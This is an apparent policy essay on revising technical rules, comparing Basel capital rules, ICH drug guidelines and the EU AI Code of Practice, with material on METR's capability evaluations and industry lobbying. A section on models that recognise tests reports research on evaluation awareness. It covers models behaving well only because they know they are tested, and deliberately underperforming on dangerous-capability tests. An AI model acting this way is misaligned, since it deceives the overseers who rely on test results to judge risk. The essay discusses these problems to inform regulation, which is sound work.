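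Much of the spread came from ordinary modelling choices, such as how much past data to use and how to turn a one-day loss into a ten-day loss. When the Committee removed the differences in three such choices, the variation in value-at-risk fell by about a third. Banks also disagreed about how far gains on one position offset losses on another. For the portfolio that combined everything, their estimates of this diversification benefit ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks add up to $100 million, a 60% benefit leaves a combined risk of $40 million, and an 87% benefit leaves $13 million.

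The Committee wanted to narrow the range of banks' results, because a capital ratio means little if it depends on which bank calculated it. It did not say which banks were right, and it did not want them all to agree. It warned that identical models could make the financial system less stable, since banks that measure risk in the same way may all sell the same assets at once.

### The output floor

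The output floor, which the Committee agreed in December 2017 after heavy lobbying over the percentage, limits the effect of a low modelled figure. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its internal models and once with the standard weights that the Committee sets for everyone. The figure that counts is

required risk-weighted assets = max(internal figure, 0.725 × standardised figure).

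Suppose three banks hold identical assets, for which the standard weights give $100 billion. The floor is then $72.5 billion. With a minimum ratio of 8%, the three banks need the following capital:

| Bank | Internal figure ($ billion) | Figure that counts ($ billion) | Capital without the floor ($ billion) | Capital with the floor ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 72.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
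| Y | 65 | 72.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Z | 85 | 85 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The floor reduces the gap between the highest and lowest requirements from $2.8 billion to $1 billion, even if nobody knows which internal model is wrong.

The main objection to the floor is that bank X's assets may be safer than the standard weights suggest, in which case the floor makes it hold $1.8 billion too much capital. The floor also brings back some of the old arbitrage, because once it binds, a safe company loan and a risky one with the same standard weight need the same capital. The revised standard weights are finer than those of Basel I, so this problem is smaller than it was in the 1990s.

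A floor also has to be calculated from something the banks don't control. In the 2013 exercise, one of the trading models already had a floor, but the floor varied between banks even more than the model's results did, because every bank calculated it with other internal models.

### METR changes its own test

Developers of frontier models are in roughly the same position as banks that use internal models. They choose the tests, run most of them and interpret the results, and the EU Code calls for state-of-the-art methods without specifying which ones. A good public example of replacing a test comes from METR, which is not a developer, and its estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

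In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, and moved to different testing software. It then redid its estimates for 14 models. It also ran several models on the same tasks with the old and new software, and found that the switch in software explained only a small part of the changes in the estimates.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
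|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), minutes | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5, minutes | 138 | 214 |
| Doubling time since 2023, days | 165 | 131 |

If a code had required stricter safeguards at a time horizon of three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on the old tasks and above it on the new ones, with no change to the model. The two doubling times imply that time horizons grow by a factor of about 4.6 or 6.9 a year. The new estimates generally fell within the uncertainty of the old ones, so the two tests do not contradict each other. But a legal threshold is a single number, so a regulator would have had to say which test counted.

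METR left more than half of the 33 models in the old set of estimates out of the new one, some because they were far from the frontier and others because they needed different software or were no longer publicly available. A regulator can still read a 1998 report on a rat study, but it may not be able to test a 2023 model that the developer has withdrawn.

Five weeks later, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the enlarged set was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

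METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported the doubling time of about 3.6 months in November, and found that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They also tried work that has no checkable answer, including a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. A year earlier every model's work had been "clearly below the bar", but Claude Opus 5.5's was now "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the staff still considered none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

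Measuring has become harder for fairly ordinary reasons. Paying several experts to spend a week on each of a hundred tasks would be very expensive, so METR mostly estimates how long the tasks take people (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Tasks that require judgment need human graders, and METR has only a few such tasks.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Faisal cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam from data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published about real-world work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolating METR's chart would give roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Both measurements could be sound, because employees may well give the models messier work than METR does.

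Two reanalyses help show which of METR's numbers a rule could rely on. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is a little over four months of progress at the current rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

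So the doubling time is good enough for deciding how often to review a code, but the time horizon of a particular model is an unreliable basis for a threshold, at least without a margin of several months.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the rats in the S1B study, AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the newer model rarely recognized tests.

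Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, that tries to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 on all six models studied, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is well short of perfect, but it means the models have information they could use to tell a test from ordinary use.

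The effect on behaviour is less predictable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews earlier experiments in which researchers artificially changed how strongly a model represented that it was in a test. The size and even the direction of the resulting change in behaviour differed between models, so a regulator can't correct for awareness by taking a fixed percentage off every score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

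Running the old and new tests in parallel will not catch a model that recognises both and behaves well only because of that. The results will agree, and both will be wrong. The same applies to a model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills.

The heart-rhythm trial's use of a drug with a known effect suggests a partial remedy. Researchers can build a "model organism", a model deliberately given a particular trait, and see whether a test detects that trait. The model organism in the November 2026 paper has a marker that labels each instance of awareness, so researchers can compare a detection method's results with known answers. A safety code could require a new test to catch a few such models before anyone relies on it. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, because a planted trait may be easier to detect than one a model acquired by accident in training.

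### Parallel running for frontier models

In some ways parallel running is much easier with AI than with medicines. The same model can take both tests repeatedly, and many tests take only days. A developer that wanted to change its hacking test could run the old and new versions on its latest model and the two before it, and publish all six results with its proposal for the new threshold. Developers would have to keep withdrawn models available for testing, which takes some storage and security work. They would also have to start before the old test becomes too easy, because the comparison is useless if all three models get full marks on it.

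A study like ICH's would be harder. The nearest equivalent of the two-year rat study is an uplift study, in which people with little training attempt a difficult task, such as a laboratory procedure, with or without a model's help. These studies are slow and expensive, so developers would like to rely on automated tests. Before running an uplift study, they could send the AI Office a prediction of its results. After enough cases, it would be clearer when the automated tests are sufficient.

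But there may never be enough cases. If developers release 15 frontier models a year, collecting 45 takes three years. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the last model's time horizon would be about a thousand times as long as the first model's, and conclusions from the early cases might no longer hold. Collecting ten models over a year would be more realistic. Ten are too few to estimate an error rate, but they might reveal a warning sign that everyone had overlooked, as case 122 did.

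### A standardised floor for models

Before anyone designs a floor, it would be useful to know how much developers' assessments differ. The Basel exercise would be cheap to copy. Several developers could assess the same model with downloadable weights, each using its own methods, and a neutral body could compare the results. No developer would have to reveal its own model. If the assessments were close, there would be little need for a floor.

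Suppose they were not. A floor would then limit how far a developer's own assessment can fall below a standard one. Say that both give a score for hacking ability from 0 to 100, and that stricter safeguards begin at 50. The developer's tests put a model at 35, and an outside evaluator's standard test puts it at 80. With the Basel percentage, the score that counts is

max(35, 0.725 × 80) = 58,

so the developer has to apply the safeguards.

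A percentage floor is hard to defend for AI models. Basel's 72.5% floor works because risk-weighted assets are measured in dollars, but 72.5% of a test score has no clear meaning. A floor in risk levels would make more sense. If the standard test puts a model at level 3, the developer could use its own evidence to argue for level 2, but no lower.

A standard test for AI would also go out of date much faster than Basel's standard weights, which can stay in force for a decade. If its questions were public, they would probably end up in training data, as those of SWE-bench Verified did. The evaluator would therefore have to keep the questions secret and replace them often, with a parallel run each time. If a model does worse whenever it recognises a test, both the developer's score and the floor will be too low. The Committee found the same weakness in floors that banks had calculated with their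 own models.

Banks can also check every trading day whether they lost more than their models predicted, which gives them 250 results after a year. AI developers cannot check an estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because the data would have to come from actual catastrophes. This strengthens the case for a floor, since it is the remaining protection when an internal figure is wrong, but it also means that nobody can tell from experience whether the floor is set at the right level.

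Someone also has to be able to see how the developer got its answer. In the Basel exercise, an international team of supervisors visited six of the banks and asked detailed questions about their models. METR had similarly close access to a developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Bank supervisors also keep most of what they see secret, but unlike METR, they can order a bank to change its model.

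## Lobbying during revisions

A revision reopens questions that the old rule had settled, and the firms that must follow the new rule have by far the most at stake. For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, raising the minimum ratio by one percentage point requires another $5 billion in capital. Each of its customers gets only a slightly safer bank, which is too small a benefit to justify writing to the Basel Committee, so most comment letters come from banks.

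Some of those letters improve the rule, because a firm is often the first to see that a draft won't work in practice. The worry is capture, in which regulated firms get a rule that serves them at everyone else's expense.

### The large banks and Basel II

In 1999 the Basel Committee promised that Basel II would keep at least the existing amount of capital in the banking system and would treat banks more equally. Lall (2011) argues in *From failure to failure* that the final text did neither, because large international banks had captured the revision. Lall, a political scientist, compared successive drafts with the banks' submissions and interviewed participants.

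1. Making a rule is a long bargain in several stages, and the result reflects what the participants want.
2. Some participants arrive well before others. They are the ones who know what the regulators are planning, usually through personal contacts.
3. Early choices are hard to undo. Regulators and firms invest in the chosen approach, so abandoning it costs more as time passes.
4. Nobody outside the room can reject the deal. National lawmakers formally approve most Basel agreements, but capital rules are too technical for them to examine properly.

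If all four conditions hold, whoever arrives first gets most of what it wants. Without the fourth, Lall expects arriving early to help little, because lawmakers closely examine the agreement and the losers can still get it rejected.

Large banks became involved in Basel II early through the Institute of International Finance (IIF), their lobby in Washington. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee until 1988, was one of the IIF's founders. In 1995 a later chair of the Committee agreed with the IIF's managing director to hold confidential discussions between banks and supervisors. The IIF set up a committee to advise on the drafting before negotiations on Basel II began.

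The IIF first asked in November 1997 for banks to be allowed to use their own credit ratings of borrowers to calculate capital requirements. Regulators were doubtful. At a conference in September 1998, Bank of England economists described "significant hurdles", and two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first proposal, in June 1999, covered the idea in a few paragraphs. By mid-2000, after more lobbying, every member of the Committee supported it, and the second draft in 2001 set it out in detail.

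Smaller banks noticed only then. An official of an American community bank association told Lall that the approach was by that time "already set in stone". In 2002 five large developing countries complained that their banks would be at a disadvantage. According to an observer from the International Monetary Fund, the Committee's chair accused them of trying to derail the process.

The large banks gained a lot. A US trial calculation found that banks using their own models would need 15.5% less capital on average. A later international calculation found a reduction of up to 26.7% for such banks and an increase of 1.7% for banks using the standard weights.

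Lall gives a similar account of securitisations, the bundles of loans that banks sold to investors. In 1999 the Committee proposed risk weights based on credit ratings. Banks called them excessive, and by 2004 the Committee had cut them heavily for banks that used their own models. The last two columns show the capital a bank needed at the 8% ratio to hold $100 million of such securities.

| Credit rating | Weight proposed in 1999 | Weight in 2004 | Capital, 1999 proposal ($ million) | Capital, 2004 text ($ million) |
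|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 20% | 7% | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| A | 50% | 12% | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| BBB+ | 100% | 35% | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| BB | 150% | 60% | 12.0 | 4.8 |

Securitisations caused some of the largest losses in the financial crisis a few years later. After dealers objected, the Committee also dropped a proposed charge for credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book", a Committee member told Lall afterwards.

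The banks' early arrival explains the internal ratings better than it explains the cuts to securitisation weights in the table. The weights were in the public draft of 1999, so anyone could have defended them, but the Committee still cut most of them by about two-thirds or more. A simpler explanation is that the banks had money at stake and nobody on the other side did. If so, opening the process to everyone earlier would help less than Lall hopes, because many of those invited would not come.

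The sequence of events also fits the idea that banks persuaded regulators. Regulators already knew that banks were exploiting Basel I's crude weights, and banks' own ratings did at least distinguish a safe company from a risky one. Wann (2010), in *Global financial governance and the question of influence*, describes private influence as supply and demand, in which regulators want things that private firms can provide and firms provide them to shape the outcome. On this view, the Committee needed the banks' knowledge of risk models and would have gone to them even if nobody had lobbied. The result is no safer for that, since the people who explained the models also profited from them.

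### How often the industry gets its way

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations through archives and interviews and reached a different conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the people writing Basel II but often failed to influence them, and when they succeeded, their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed. Conflict between businesses made a large difference, which fits Lall's account fairly well, since the small banks that might have created such conflict arrived late.

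Commain (2022), in *When Does Finance Win?*, divided Basel III into 29 issues and compared the Committee's first proposal on each with the final text. The final text was looser on 17 issues, stricter on two, and little changed or unchanged on the other ten. The loosening was at least significant on 12 of the 17, including credit risk, market risk and liquidity.

Commain then used text analysis on comments from 817 organisations and individuals to work out what each wanted. In 1,051 cases a European financial group took a position on an issue, and in all but eight it wanted looser rules. In 541 cases, or 51%, the group got a significant change in the direction it wanted.

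That percentage is easy to misread. Every group that commented on an issue counts separately, so one concession that 80 banks asked for counts as 80 successes. Commain also measures change from the first published proposal, so the method misses anything banks achieved earlier. And a regulator who expects to be bargained down may start high, so a looser final text could be what the regulator wanted all along.

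Coalitions obtained significant concessions only when they were large or the issue was complex. Even strong lobbying failed when the issue was simple and political leaders had publicly committed to a stricter rule. Banks fought the leverage ratio hard, for example, but it was adopted with only limited concessions.

Banks often exert influence through their own regulators. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used leaked records of the positions that American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators took on Basel II and III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The positions of smaller banks made no difference, even in countries where those banks together made up most of the system, which is evidence against the view that regulators were only protecting national stability.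 The effect was strongest among regulators who had worked at large banks. The researchers judged that the Committee had diluted or delayed 11 of 30 issues, fewer than Commain's 17, though the two studies divide up the rules differently and cover different periods.

### Basel III

Lall expected Basel III to fail in the same way. In 2009, when public anger was at its height, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies directed the reform, and the banks' lobbying had little success. In 2010 the details went back to the Committee, and Lall argues that the banks then regained control. The Committee raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%.

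Whether that counts as failure depends on the comparison. The new total of 7% was more than three times the old minimum, and the Committee had also tightened the definition of capital. But the ten largest banks all reported more than 9% in 2007, just before the crisis, under a looser definition. Economists at the Bank of England thought the best ratio was at least twice what the Committee had agreed. In *Third time lucky or out after three strikes?*, Porter (2011) thought that Basel III served the public on balance, and proposed a more practical test: whether a rule is hard on the industry and, if so, whether the industry manages to reverse it.

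Some of the rules passed that test, but the liquidity rule did less well. Lall had expected the leverage ratio and the surcharge for the most important banks to remain at supervisors' discretion, but the Committee made both binding.

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In April 2010 the IIF asked the Committee to assume a milder crisis and to count more kinds of bond as easily sold, and within months the Committee did both. On 6 January 2013 the governors who oversee the Committee loosened the rule again. They let banks count some shares and mortgage-backed securities, at a discount and up to a limit. They also lowered the assumed withdrawals from 75% to 40% for uninsured deposits that companies don't need for the bank's payment services. Finally, they gave banks until 2019 to meet the ratio in full,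 with 60% required in 2015.

For a bank with $10 billion of these deposits, the 2010 text would have required

0.75 × $10 billion = $7.5 billion

of liquid assets from January 2015. Under the 2013 text it needed

0.60 × 0.40 × $10 billion = $2.4 billion,

rising to $4 billion by 2019.

The governors said they chose the slower start to avoid disrupting lending while banks were still recovering, which was reasonable in the middle of the European debt crisis. That reason doesn't justify the lower withdrawal rate, which is permanent. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, mostly companies with uninsured deposits, withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. Few banks depend so heavily on one group of customers, but a rate of 40% over a month no longer looks cautious.

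### The fight over 72.5%

The output floor limits how far a bank's internal models can reduce its capital requirement, and the argument was over the percentage. When the Committee proposed the new floor in December 2014, it left the number open, and in March 2016 it said that it was considering something between 60% and 90%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets on the standard weights, each 2.5 percentage points on the floor is worth

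0.08 × 0.025 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

of capital, if the floor binds.

European banks relied most on internal models, and their regulators moved towards the banks' position. Haselmann and colleagues quote Andreas Dombret, the German central bank's head of supervision, who called the output floor "a reasonable approach" in October 2015. In November 2016 he listed "not introducing an output floor" among Germany's aims for the coming negotiations. The researchers attribute the change to the fact that a floor would have made Germany's largest bank more likely to fall short of its capital requirement.

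The governors had planned to approve the package in January 2017, but they postponed the meeting because members still disagreed. The United States wanted a high floor, while France and Germany wanted a low one or none. In December 2017 they agreed on a floor of 72.5%, halfway between the 70% and 75% still under discussion.

Commain reports the Committee's estimate that the new floor would raise the minimum capital of large international banks by 1.9% on average and constrain 32.4% of them, compared with 19.7% under the old floor based on Basel I. Commain counts the calculation of minimum capital as one of the two issues on which the final rules were stricter than the first proposals. But this compares the final rules with the 2009 texts, which had no new floor, so it shows little about how much the Europeans obtained in the last two years of bargaining. They probably gained less from that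 bargaining than from the delay, because EU banks did not have to apply the floor until 2025.

### The American capital rule

The campaign against the American version of Basel III did far more to change the numbers. In July 2023 the agencies proposed a rule that would have raised the capital requirements of the largest banks by 19%. MLex, a regulatory news service, describes "a groundswell of opposition" from banks, small businesses and nonprofits, who said the rule would reduce lending. Bank trade groups also ran television advertisements against it. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a revised version with an increase of 9%, but the agencies never issued it.

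Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the March 2026 package as the second full attempt to write the 2017 text into American rules. Estimates of its effect differ because they cover different changes. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* reports that the part implementing Basel III would raise capital requirements by 1.4% on average for some banks. CU Times' *Regulators Propose Lower Capital Requirements for Large Banks, Drawing Industry Response* (2026) gives a 2.4% reduction for large banks, which probably includes a lower surcharge for the largest. MLex gives a 4.8% reduction, which also counts planned changes to the annual stress tests.

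| Version | Change for the largest banks | Capital for a bank that needed $100 billion before |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, July 2023 | +19% | $119 billion |
| Outline, September 2024 | +9% | $109 billion |
| Proposals, March 2026 | −2.4% | $97.6 billion |
| Proposals, March 2026, with stress-test changes | −4.8% | $95.2 billion |

The agencies measured each change against the rules in force at the time, so the last column is only a rough guide.

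The fall from 19% to 9% is better evidence that lobbying worked than the later fall to a net reduction. Barr led the work on both of the earlier versions, and the presidential election was still two months away when the figure fell to 9%. The net reduction came after a change of government and under a new vice chair for supervision, so the election may have contributed to it as much as the banks' lobbying did.

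The 2026 package also gave few banks a reason to object. According to Holland & Knight, it would cut requirements by 5.2% for regional banks and by 7.8% for community banks. Under Basel II, by contrast, small banks had complained that the new rules favoured their larger competitors, and Young had found that this kind of business conflict mattered most.

The American case also weakens Lall's fourth premise. Lall thought that real scrutiny at home would protect the public, because the losers could reject a bad deal. In the United States, domestic scrutiny overturned the strict 2017 text, and the losers with the resources to use that scrutiny were the largest banks.

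Peer reviews of adoption would miss much of this because they compare national rules with the Basel text. A country can adopt that text faithfully and still reduce total capital by relaxing its own rules that go beyond Basel.

### Industry inside ICH

Drug companies don't need to lobby ICH from outside, because their associations helped found it and their experts draft its guidelines alongside regulators. Until 2015, industry representatives also sat on the committee that ran the whole process.

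ICH's 2015 reform left the adoption of guidelines to regulators alone, but company experts kept their seats in the working groups, where they can object to draft wording before anyone outside has read it. If Lall is right that early choices matter most, the reform took away the less important part of industry's power.

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed had criticised ICH on more basic grounds in a 2002 article in *Social Studies of Science* about its toxicology guidelines of the 1990s. They argued that regulators and companies used the language of scientific progress to justify looser safety testing, and that patients were unlikely to benefit. ICH had, for example, cut the longest routine toxicity study in rodents from twelve months to six. A shorter test saves companies money whether or not it is adequate, so regulators can't take their support as evidence that it is.

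The later revision of the rat cancer study partly answers this criticism. Industry wanted to drop the two-year study there too, but regulators tested companies' predictions and then accepted far fewer exemptions than the companies had asked for. Because industry could influence what the revision considered but not decide its outcome, this is one of the better models for how regulated firms can take part in a revision.

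Academics who run trials, by contrast, had no seat at ICH. When ICH proposed the addendum to E6, 119 trialists from 22 countries signed an open letter against it, with the support of five research organisations. According to Oxford Population Health's *Problems with ICH-GCP*, their main complaints were that ICH insisted its 20-year-old text was still correct and that the addendum would add contradictions to it. They also objected that ICH worked in secret and that its members did not include academic trialists, research funders or patients.

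ICH adopted the addendum anyway in 2016. The working group had already agreed on its draft when the letter arrived, so the objectors were in much the same position as the small banks in 2001. Three years later, though, ICH decided on the complete rewrite they had wanted. *Informing the Renovations to the ICH E6 GCP Guideline* (2020) presented 174 pages of findings from an open call for comments before the rewrite's public draft existed. Its publisher, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, had little to do with drafting the addendum. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2023) list the open letter among the material behind the rewrite.

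E6(R3)'s risk-based approach answered most of the complaint about the text, and the new version also stresses engaging interested parties, according to Citeline's *ICH Heralds New Era For Clinical Trials With Renovated E6(R3) Guideline*. The complaint about membership stands, since ICH's members are still regulators and industry associations. The trialists also had an advantage that the small banks lacked. Companies were tired of the old checking too, so nobody had to overcome industry opposition to get E6 rewritten.

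### The EU Code

The thirteen experts who led the Code's drafting were not allowed to have financial interests in the companies concerned. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held separate workshops for developers.

Two groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said that this gave technology companies "structural advantages", as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews and lobbying papers, including one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Both groups exist to oppose corporate influence, so their reading of the papers is not neutral. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission against the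 Code, a form of pressure that European civil society could not match.

The third draft, in March 2025, dropped the key performance indicators, which would have measured whether a company was meeting each commitment. One might have been the share of serious incidents that a developer reported on time. The drafters said that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead and wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy measures, which companies can satisfy on paper. That is a reasonable concern, given what banks did with risk weights. But companies would have disliked even perfect indicators, and removing them leaves the AI Office with fewer numbers it could use to tell when a commitment has stopped working.

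The same draft moved fundamental rights out of the core list of systemic risks. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters reasoned that developers can't foresee all the later uses of a model, so the companies that build on it should carry the responsibility. The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

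*How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, an industry association's policy site, complained that the third draft still risked putting signatories at a disadvantage. It described that draft as the last one open to stakeholder feedback, which closed on 30 March. The final text came out on 10 July, so the drafters worked for more than three months without showing the public a new version. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access during that time, although nearly 1,000 stakeholders had taken part in the working groups.

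Developers and their critics both got something from the last round. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that developers had "obtained important concessions" and that members of parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

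Meta refused to sign that July, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal may have left the AI Office with less information, but it suggests that the drafters stopped making concessions before every company was satisfied. Nobody can say whether one or two more indicators would have led OpenAI or Google to refuse as well.

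Signatories now also have a standing forum with the AI Office, the Signatory Taskforce. According to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*, the AI Office chairs the Taskforce, and most signatories have chosen to join. Academics, civil society groups and the companies that build on the models have no seats, although the Taskforce may ask outsiders for their views. The AI Office has promised to register the meetings and publish short summaries, with exceptions for commercial secrets.

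Lall's second and third premises therefore apply much more to a second version of the Code than to the first. Signatories will have compliance systems to protect, will already have discussed with the AI Office what works, and will know what changes are coming long before anyone else.

### The most exposed stage

Basel's rules are most exposed to lobbying during national adoption. Bargaining inside the Committee moved the output floor by a few percentage points, whereas the American campaign turned a 19% increase into a proposed reduction. During adoption, a bank needs to persuade only its own government, which worries about competing with other countries, and the other members can do little if that government weakens the rules.

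ICH has little trouble with lobbying in the later stages because industry has already given its views by then. The vulnerable stage is therefore the first, when a small group agrees on a draft in private. A mistake at that stage can take years to correct, as the E6 addendum showed.

The Code combines both weaknesses, because companies can threaten not to sign throughout the drafting. The threat is most powerful between the last public draft and the signing, when the AI Office needs signatures quickly and outsiders cannot see what is changing. Under the third draft, companies would have to sign any update separately, so this period will recur with each new version.

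### Safeguards with a record

Publishing comments is the easiest safeguard, and the Basel Committee has done it for years. It did not stop the Committee from loosening its rules on 17 of 29 issues, but Commain could not have made that count without the letters. A regulator who knows that someone may compare the letters with the final text also has a reason to explain each change. With little effort, the drafters of the Code could also publish the text a few weeks before it becomes final, marked with the changes since the last public draft.

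An independent estimate of costs helps when the only other figures come from industry. In June 2010 the IIF claimed that raising capital ratios by two percentage points would reduce output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and eliminate more than nine million jobs. Two months later the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, estimated the loss of output at 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. Lall points out that regulators still decided against much higher requirements a month later. An independent estimate doesn't guarantee that regulators will act on it, but without this one ministers would have quoted the IIF's figure.

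Political commitment to a simple rule has the best record against lobbying. It secured the leverage ratio despite determined opposition, and Commain found nothing that overcame such opposition in the other cases. But this commitment is hard to arrange. Leaders paid attention to capital rules for about two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and a revision in a quiet year can't count on them. Simple rules are also easier to get around, as Basel I showed. For frontier models, the approach suits duties such as publishing evaluation results by a certain date, which ministers can understand and lawyers will find difficult to complicate.

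Opposition from other businesses is worth encouraging for the same reason. Insurers, banks and software companies all stand to lose if a frontier model helps criminals break into their systems, and some of them can afford lobbyists. Like the community banks in 1999, they are affected by a rule they have probably not heard about. The AI Office could tell them when it starts considering a revision, instead of waiting until it has a draft.

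Haselmann and colleagues found that regulators who had worked at a large bank were the most closely aligned with large banks, which gives some statistical support to rules on conflicts of interest. People also move from regulation to industry. Patricia Jackson, whose 1999 review for the Committee described how banks were evading Basel I, was chairing an IIF working group on ratings while the Committee negotiated Basel III. Nothing suggests that this was improper, and a ban on such moves would make expertise harder to find, because few people understand bank models without having worked with them. The shortage is worse in AI, where many of those who know how the most capable models behave work at or own shares in the companies that build them. The EU found thirteen drafters without financial interests in 2024, but it may struggle to find thirteen more for each new version of the Code.

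## How the EU Code of Practice is kept current

The text of the EU Code has stayed the same since July 2025, but the work it requires of signatories can change from month to month. Most updates occur in documents that developers write themselves.

| Text | Who changes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in the AI Act | The Commission | When technology makes it necessary |
| The Code | Drafters whom the AI Office brings together; developers then sign | AI Office review at least every two years |
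| Framework | The developer | Assessment at least every 12 months |
| Model Report | The developer | At least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |

The Commission can change the threshold without any company's consent, but each developer judges for itself whether a new discovery has made its Model Report wrong.

### What the AI Act provides

Article 51 of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission could therefore change the threshold within a year, without going through the full legislative process. The threshold was still 10^25 operations on 20 July 2026, when the Commission last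 updated its questions and answers on the Code. The Code's drafters had warned a year earlier that the threshold would soon cover too many models.

The drafters also suggested two remedies that would not change the threshold. The Commission could give developers a quick way to contest the presumption that a model above the threshold carries systemic risk. It could also publish a single document announcing that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

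Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office must, "as appropriate", "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the codes of practice", particularly as new standards emerge. The article sets no date for a review and names no event that should start one.

The EU amended the Act before anyone had revised the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amended text, which *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces, keeps the sentence on review but changes who decides whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, used to decide together, but now the Commission decides after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

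The amended article also no longer contains the sentence that let the Commission give a code general validity across the Union. That power might have helped with developers that refuse to sign a new version, although it was unclear whether it could bind them. The Commission may still write common rules for all developers through implementing acts if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. This is an awkward way to make a routine update, since the AI Office would first have to declare the existing Code inadequate. The power to write common rules also appears in the same sentence as a 2025 deadline, so a developer could argue that it covered only the first version of the Code.

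The Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, ten months after the developers' duties began. Under the 2024 wording of Article 90, the Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission can then classify a model as carrying systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. This could catch a small model that was distilled from a much larger one and that a narrow compute count would miss.

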